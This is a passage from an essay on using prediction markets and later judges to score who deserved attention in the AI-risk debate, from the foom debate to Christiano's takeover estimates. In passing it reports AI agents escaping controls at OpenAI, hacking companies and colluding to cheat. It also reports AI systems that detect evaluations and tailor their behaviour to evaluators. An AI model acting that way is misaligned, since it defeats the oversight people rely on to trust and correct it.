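The markets also took a lot of staff time, about 50 minutes per paper by Thomson's estimate, and some university representatives thought existing methods were more efficient. At $50 an hour, the $10 that Hanson sets aside for each market would pay for about 12 minutes. Thomson suggests using a statistical model to pick out the clearly strong and clearly weak papers, a market to assess those in between, and a panel to read the ones on which the model and the market disagree. In Hanson's scheme, those last papers would probably be the most interesting.

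### Markets that forecast a community's later opinion

The longest-running example of a market on later attention may be on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Each year its users vote on which posts at least a year old have held up best, and the top fifty go into a permanent collection. In February 2024, kave announced prediction markets on the outcome in *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*. A popular new post now automatically gets a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Each market opens at 14%, roughly the share of popular posts that make the top fifty, and many attract no traders. In Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, a single trader had moved the price to 24%.

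The review of posts from 2024 ended in early 2026. According to *voting results for the 2024 review*, users had written 4,826 posts that year and nominated 671 of them, and 363 people voted. A list of markets on Manifold gives the last price for twenty of these posts. Two posts priced at 90% or more, "On green" and "'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology", made the top fifty. A third, "My Clients, The Liars", was at 85% and had the most traders of the twenty, but it appears to have missed the top fifty. The other seventeen were at 21% or lower. Their prices together implied that one or two would get in, and one apparently did, a post about over-optimistic planning priced at 10% with only six traders.

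These prices were sensible on the whole, but twenty markets are too few to prove much, and the last prices may reflect hints that emerged during the review. A more basic limitation is that only popular posts get a market automatically, so a post that everyone ignored never gets a price. The markets can therefore predict only which admired posts people will still admire a year or two later. The voters also belong to the same community that made the posts popular, so they are a poor stand-in for historians with a different outlook.

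In *Information Markets, Decision Markets, Attention Markets, Action Markets*, Alexander (2022) describes a quicker way to help someone nobody will listen to. A man named Kevin thought he had found a flaw in Manifold's betting system, so he opened a market on whether the developers would agree if they took the time to understand his objection. The price was high, the developers looked into it, and they agreed. Alexander calls this an attention market. He imagines the computer scientist Scott Aaronson using such markets to decide which of the physics manifestos strangers send him are worth reading.

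Kevin needed only the attention of a few living people, so he got his answer quickly and the market could settle without historians. Busy people could also use the price to decide what to read next. But an expert who reads only the manifestos with high prices recreates the selection problem from Dynomight's example, because bets on the rest never count. The expert must also be willing to say in public that something wasted his time. Alexander admits that he might not manage this if a high price led him to read an appeal for orphans.

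Traders also need a reason to do the work. Alexander was reviewing the research on pregnancy interventions while people bet on which one he would find most promising. Most of the way through, he could see that the market ranked some interventions near the top that belonged near the bottom. He wasn't surprised, because hardly anyone would do twenty hours of reading for a small amount of play money. As a poor medical student, he had once done that much reading to win a $5,000 prize for a review of mineral supplements.

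Larger stakes would bring more research, but they would also give scientists a stronger reason to manipulate their data for a higher price. A reader raised that worry on Overcoming Bias and added that false findings could keep high prices for a long time. More than 1,400 studies had linked a variant of one gene to depression and other disorders before a much larger sample showed that the link was false. In the meantime, a market might have priced each new study highly because it resembled the others.

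That is less of a danger when the verdict is a century away, since the historians would know how things turned out and anyone who spotted the error early could bet against the field. The reader also saw a more hopeful possibility, that authors would raise their prices by sharing their data and submitting their plans to a journal before collecting results. Either way, the incentive is weaker in the 2021 scheme than in prestige futures, because a malcontent usually submits finished work, while a young academic whose next job depends on a price has good reason to study what moves it.

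## Applying the scheme to people who warn about AI or dismiss the risk

Hanson's 2021 post doesn't mention AI risk. Extending his scheme to judge the people who argue about it is awkward because Hanson is one of them.

In 2008 Hanson began a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns about AI, over what Yudkowsky called "foom". Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else. Hanson expected many AI systems, and the economy around them, to improve together. He restated his position in a March 2023 post collected in *Our Future*, writing that foom is possible but very far from anything in our experience. He compares controlling AI to controlling firms and governments, whose leaders take some of the value they handle for themselves. He thinks people could live with AI taking two or four times as much.

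Hanson also thinks it is too early to learn much about controlling future AI, just as nobody in 1500 could have worked out how to control the organisations of the 20th century. That view implies that early warnings about AI deserved little attention, even if the danger is real. Because he already has a position on what deserved attention, somebody else should choose the works, word the question and appoint the judges.

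### What existing scorecards measure

In 2023 a LessWrong user went through some 700 pages of the debate and related writings and graded the predictions that events had since tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges the two men by whose view would have left a reader less surprised.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
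| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The grader gave Hanson a small lead overall but could not settle some questions, such as how much AI needs human knowledge. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. But the grader pointed to GPT-4, which learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written. Other readers disagreed with some of the grades, and one remarked that if people still argue about a prediction after its date has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time".

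A new grader would have more evidence to argue about. In 2023 Hanson took comfort that chatbots were nothing like self-improving agents with hidden intentions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents escaped from controls at OpenAI, hacked other companies, and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Hanson also once estimated that advanced AI would take several centuries without copies of human brains, which now looks far too slow. On the other hand, Yudkowsky's scenario required a single project to leave the rest of the world behind, and that has not happened, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both producing new mathematics with AI.

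*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

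Even a forecast full of numbers can get several different grades. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI research speeding up until a superintelligent system exterminates humanity. In February 2026, two of its forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. By July, new data had raised their main estimate to about 75% as well.

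None of these scorecards measures what would have changed if more people had listened.

### Why an accurate forecaster may not deserve more attention

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, called the forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Schmidt was right, but believing him would mainly have helped people whose decisions depended on the forecast, such as a foundation about to fund ten years of human work on one of those problems.

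A forecaster who gets the date wrong can still be worth listening to. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He thought better security might take six to twelve months (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Suppose he expects a serious theft in 2027 and it happens in 2029. A company that had listened to him would be ready, while one that had waited for a forecaster with better dates might not be.

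In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. When preparations are cheap and slow, knowing the direction is often enough. When they are expensive, as a long halt to AI development would be, a warning that comes ten years early could do a lot of damage.

Hanson's standard of intellectual progress also doesn't quite fit warnings, which people issue to prevent harm. The judges should instead ask whether more attention would have led to better decisions. They also divide a fixed total of attention among works, and no work can receive less than zero. Hanson believes that fear of nuclear accidents led to rules that have blocked most of nuclear power's potential for seventy years. If a warning about AI did similar damage, the lowest score the judges could give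 it would be zero, the same as for a blog post not worth reading.

### Drafting a question

Hanson's 2021 scheme prices works, so the organiser should start with particular lectures and articles instead of people's whole careers. These works should address the same question and come from about the same time, so that their authors had similar evidence. Otherwise people may blame one sceptic for another's mistakes. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, danluu checks the claims of a well-known critic of the AI industry. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. His forecast was bad, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

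Five works from the autumn of 2026 would make a reasonable set:

| Work | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Post by Yudkowsky and colleagues | 16 September | Building superhuman AI would kill everyone |
| Yann LeCun's remarks to *Fortune* | 1 October | "Zero concerns" about human extinction |
| Christiano's first Hinton Lecture | 9 November | High risk of an AI takeover within three years |
| Williams's essay | 22 November | Those who expect superintelligence soon have the direction right |
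| Steven Pinker's essay | 23 November | Sceptical of AI doom |

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the bluntest sceptic in the set. His claim comes from Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Pinker, a psychologist, wrote *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) after declining to debate the subject publicly with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

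Christiano's claim is the most precise. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots", while a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the American military. He put the chance of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would lower it by slowing development.

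Next, the organiser needs to measure how much attention each work received. Academic citations would miss a lecture, so he could count the articles in a fixed list of newspapers and magazines that discuss each work in its first 90 days. The last of those periods ends on 21 February 2027, and trading could open on 1 March. He would also have to decide whether to count articles about Christiano that don't mention the lecture, since the market prices only the lecture.

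The question might then read: "Divide 100 points among these works according to how much attention each should have received by the end of 2027 for people to have made the best decisions about AI by 9 November 2029." The 2029 date is three years after Christiano's lecture, and the 2027 date is earlier because attention takes time to affect decisions.

The judges would also need instructions on how to treat a risk that did not come true. Suppose someone initially thinks Christiano's 50% and a sceptic's 1% are equally likely to be the right estimate. If three years pass without a takeover, the odds move to only about two to one in the sceptic's favour. The odds move even less if governments slowed AI down, because Christiano's 50% assumed that nobody would. The judges should therefore consider how close the world came to a takeover and what people could reasonably have known in 2026.

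Finally, the organiser should name the judges before trading opens, because traders have to predict what those judges will decide. Each side could nominate two, and the four could choose a historian of technology to lead them. Nobody who works for an AI company or owns shares in one should serve. The judges would meet in January 2030.

A trial could start much sooner. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025. The latter, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Judges could compare the two works in April 2027, two years after publication.

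### No one judges after a catastrophe

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the judges find that a warning deserved more attention than it got. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would prove the warner right, and that without a catastrophe the judges would side with him 30% of the time. The chance that he deserved more attention is then 10% plus 30% of the remaining 90%, or 37%. But nobody can judge, pay or collect after the catastrophe, so traders consider only the outcomes in which people survive, and the contract trades at 30 cents.

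The error grows as catastrophe becomes more likely. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, the true probability that the warning deserved more attention is 65%, but the price is still 30 cents. The organiser can't solve this by promising that the warner wins automatically if catastrophe happens, because dead traders can't use the money. The same error benefits sceptics. A contract that pays if the warning did *not* deserve more attention would trade at 70 cents, when the true probability is 63% if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, or 35% if it is 50%.

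Readers could correct the price by adding back the missing worlds, but they would have to know how likely a catastrophe is, which is what the two sides disagree about. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% would correct a price of 30% to 30.7%, and someone who thinks it is 50% would correct it to 65%.

If a takeover left survivors, a panel could still meet, but it might not be free to find that the warnings were right. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and he says it would end human self-determination even if they didn't.

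People can bet on the catastrophe itself if the sceptic pays first. Suppose he gives the warner $100 today, and the warner repays a larger sum in 2030 if there has been no takeover. Ignoring interest, a warner who puts the risk at 50% should be willing to repay up to $200, while a sceptic who puts it at 1% should accept anything above about $101. The terms people agree to would roughly show the risk they see, although the warner might default or might just need the cash. But such a bet can't show how much attention the warning deserved.

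### Warnings that prevent the disaster

Suppose Christiano is right that the risk of an AI catastrophe is about 50%, and governments listen to him, slow AI development, and reduce the risk to 10%. The judges will then most likely meet in a world where no catastrophe happened, as they would if the danger had never existed. A careless panel would call his lecture a false alarm in both cases, although in the first it may have been the most valuable work they judged.

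A high price can improve the judges' later verdict on a neglected scientific paper. But if a high price brings a warning to readers who then remove the danger, the judges may think less of the warning. Traders who foresee this will bid less for warnings that are likely to work.

Judges can only tell a prevented disaster from an imaginary one by looking at what happened inside the companies. Early public accounts may not be enough. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that OpenAI did not acknowledge the 2026 escapes until the end of July, and that in August people learned the escapes were much worse than the first announcements had implied. The organiser could ask companies to deposit test results and incident reports with an archive that opens to the judges in 2030. A company could still refuse, but it would have to do so before anyone knew which side the records would support.

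### Getting a verdict sooner

A century is far too long to wait to settle a dispute about the next three years. Christiano said there was already meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months. A trader who agrees with him has little reason to hold a contract that pays in 2126.

A panel that meets after two to five years solves most of the financial problem. At the 3% to 7% a year that Polymarket traders seem to want for locked-up money, a contract certain to pay $1 in three years would sell for about 82 to 92 cents. Todd's review suggests that plenty of evidence about capabilities can accumulate in as little as 18 months. But Hanson wanted distant judges partly so that today's loyalties would have time to fade, and judges in 2030 will have friends, published opinions and perhaps careers on one side or the other. People on LessWrong were still arguing about the foom debate 15 years after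 it began, and experts judging recent academic papers often disagree even when they have much less at stake.

Reciprocal scoring, which the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no later judges. The organiser splits forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pays each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If both groups are careful, the best way to predict the other group's answer is usually to work out the right one. The forecasters can finish in weeks and can consider the worlds in which everyone dies, so the lack of later judges in those worlds no longer distorts the result.

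But reciprocal scoring pays people to match each other, so they have no reason to correct a mistake they share. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who privately believed 40% would have earned more by answering 5%, and the solution in September would have come too late to reward anyone for honesty. On questions about deserved attention, there is a further risk that two separated groups will agree that the famous works deserved to be famous, because that is the easiest answer to agree on.

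Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen (2023) describe a market based on a similar idea in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Traders state their forecasts one at a time, and the market has a small chance of closing after each one. If that chance is 5%, the market closes after 20 forecasts on average. The organiser then treats the last forecast as the outcome and pays earlier traders according to how much they moved the price towards it. The last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts, so his should contain the most information. He and the few traders just before him get a flat payment, because otherwise they could profit by manipulating the outcome.

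Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each trader's best strategy if everyone expects the others to be honest. The proof assumes that traders start from the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, but people who argue about AI takeover often have different background beliefs too. If most traders expect the last one to be a sceptic, they can make money by moving the price towards scepticism, whatever they believe. A flat payment also gives the last trader no financial reason to be careful, and a committed activist could take that role for free.

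The newest option is to use AI systems as judges. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so an organiser could afford many more AI verdicts than human ones, and could have every work judged without a lottery.

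However, judging who deserved more attention differs from ordinary forecasting because it requires a judgement about what would have happened if people had listened to somebody else. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, though the experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which could bias their judgements against people who warned that it would be fast.

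The institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload an old position, change one thing and play on. An organiser could test AI judges the same way. He would give a player several written warnings, record which ones the player heeded, then replay the game many times, giving more attention to each of the others. He could then compare the judge's verdict with how much attention each warning turned out to deserve. A bad score would be a reason not to use the judge, though a good score would not prove that it understands real politics.

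An AI judge also has a conflict of interest when the question is whether people should have worried more about AI, because the company that trained it may profit from one answer. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano raised a related problem in his lectures. He said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to match what the evaluator seems to be looking for. Using models from several companies would help with the conflict of interest, but it would not help with the second problem if all the models had learned to give the answer people wanted to hear.
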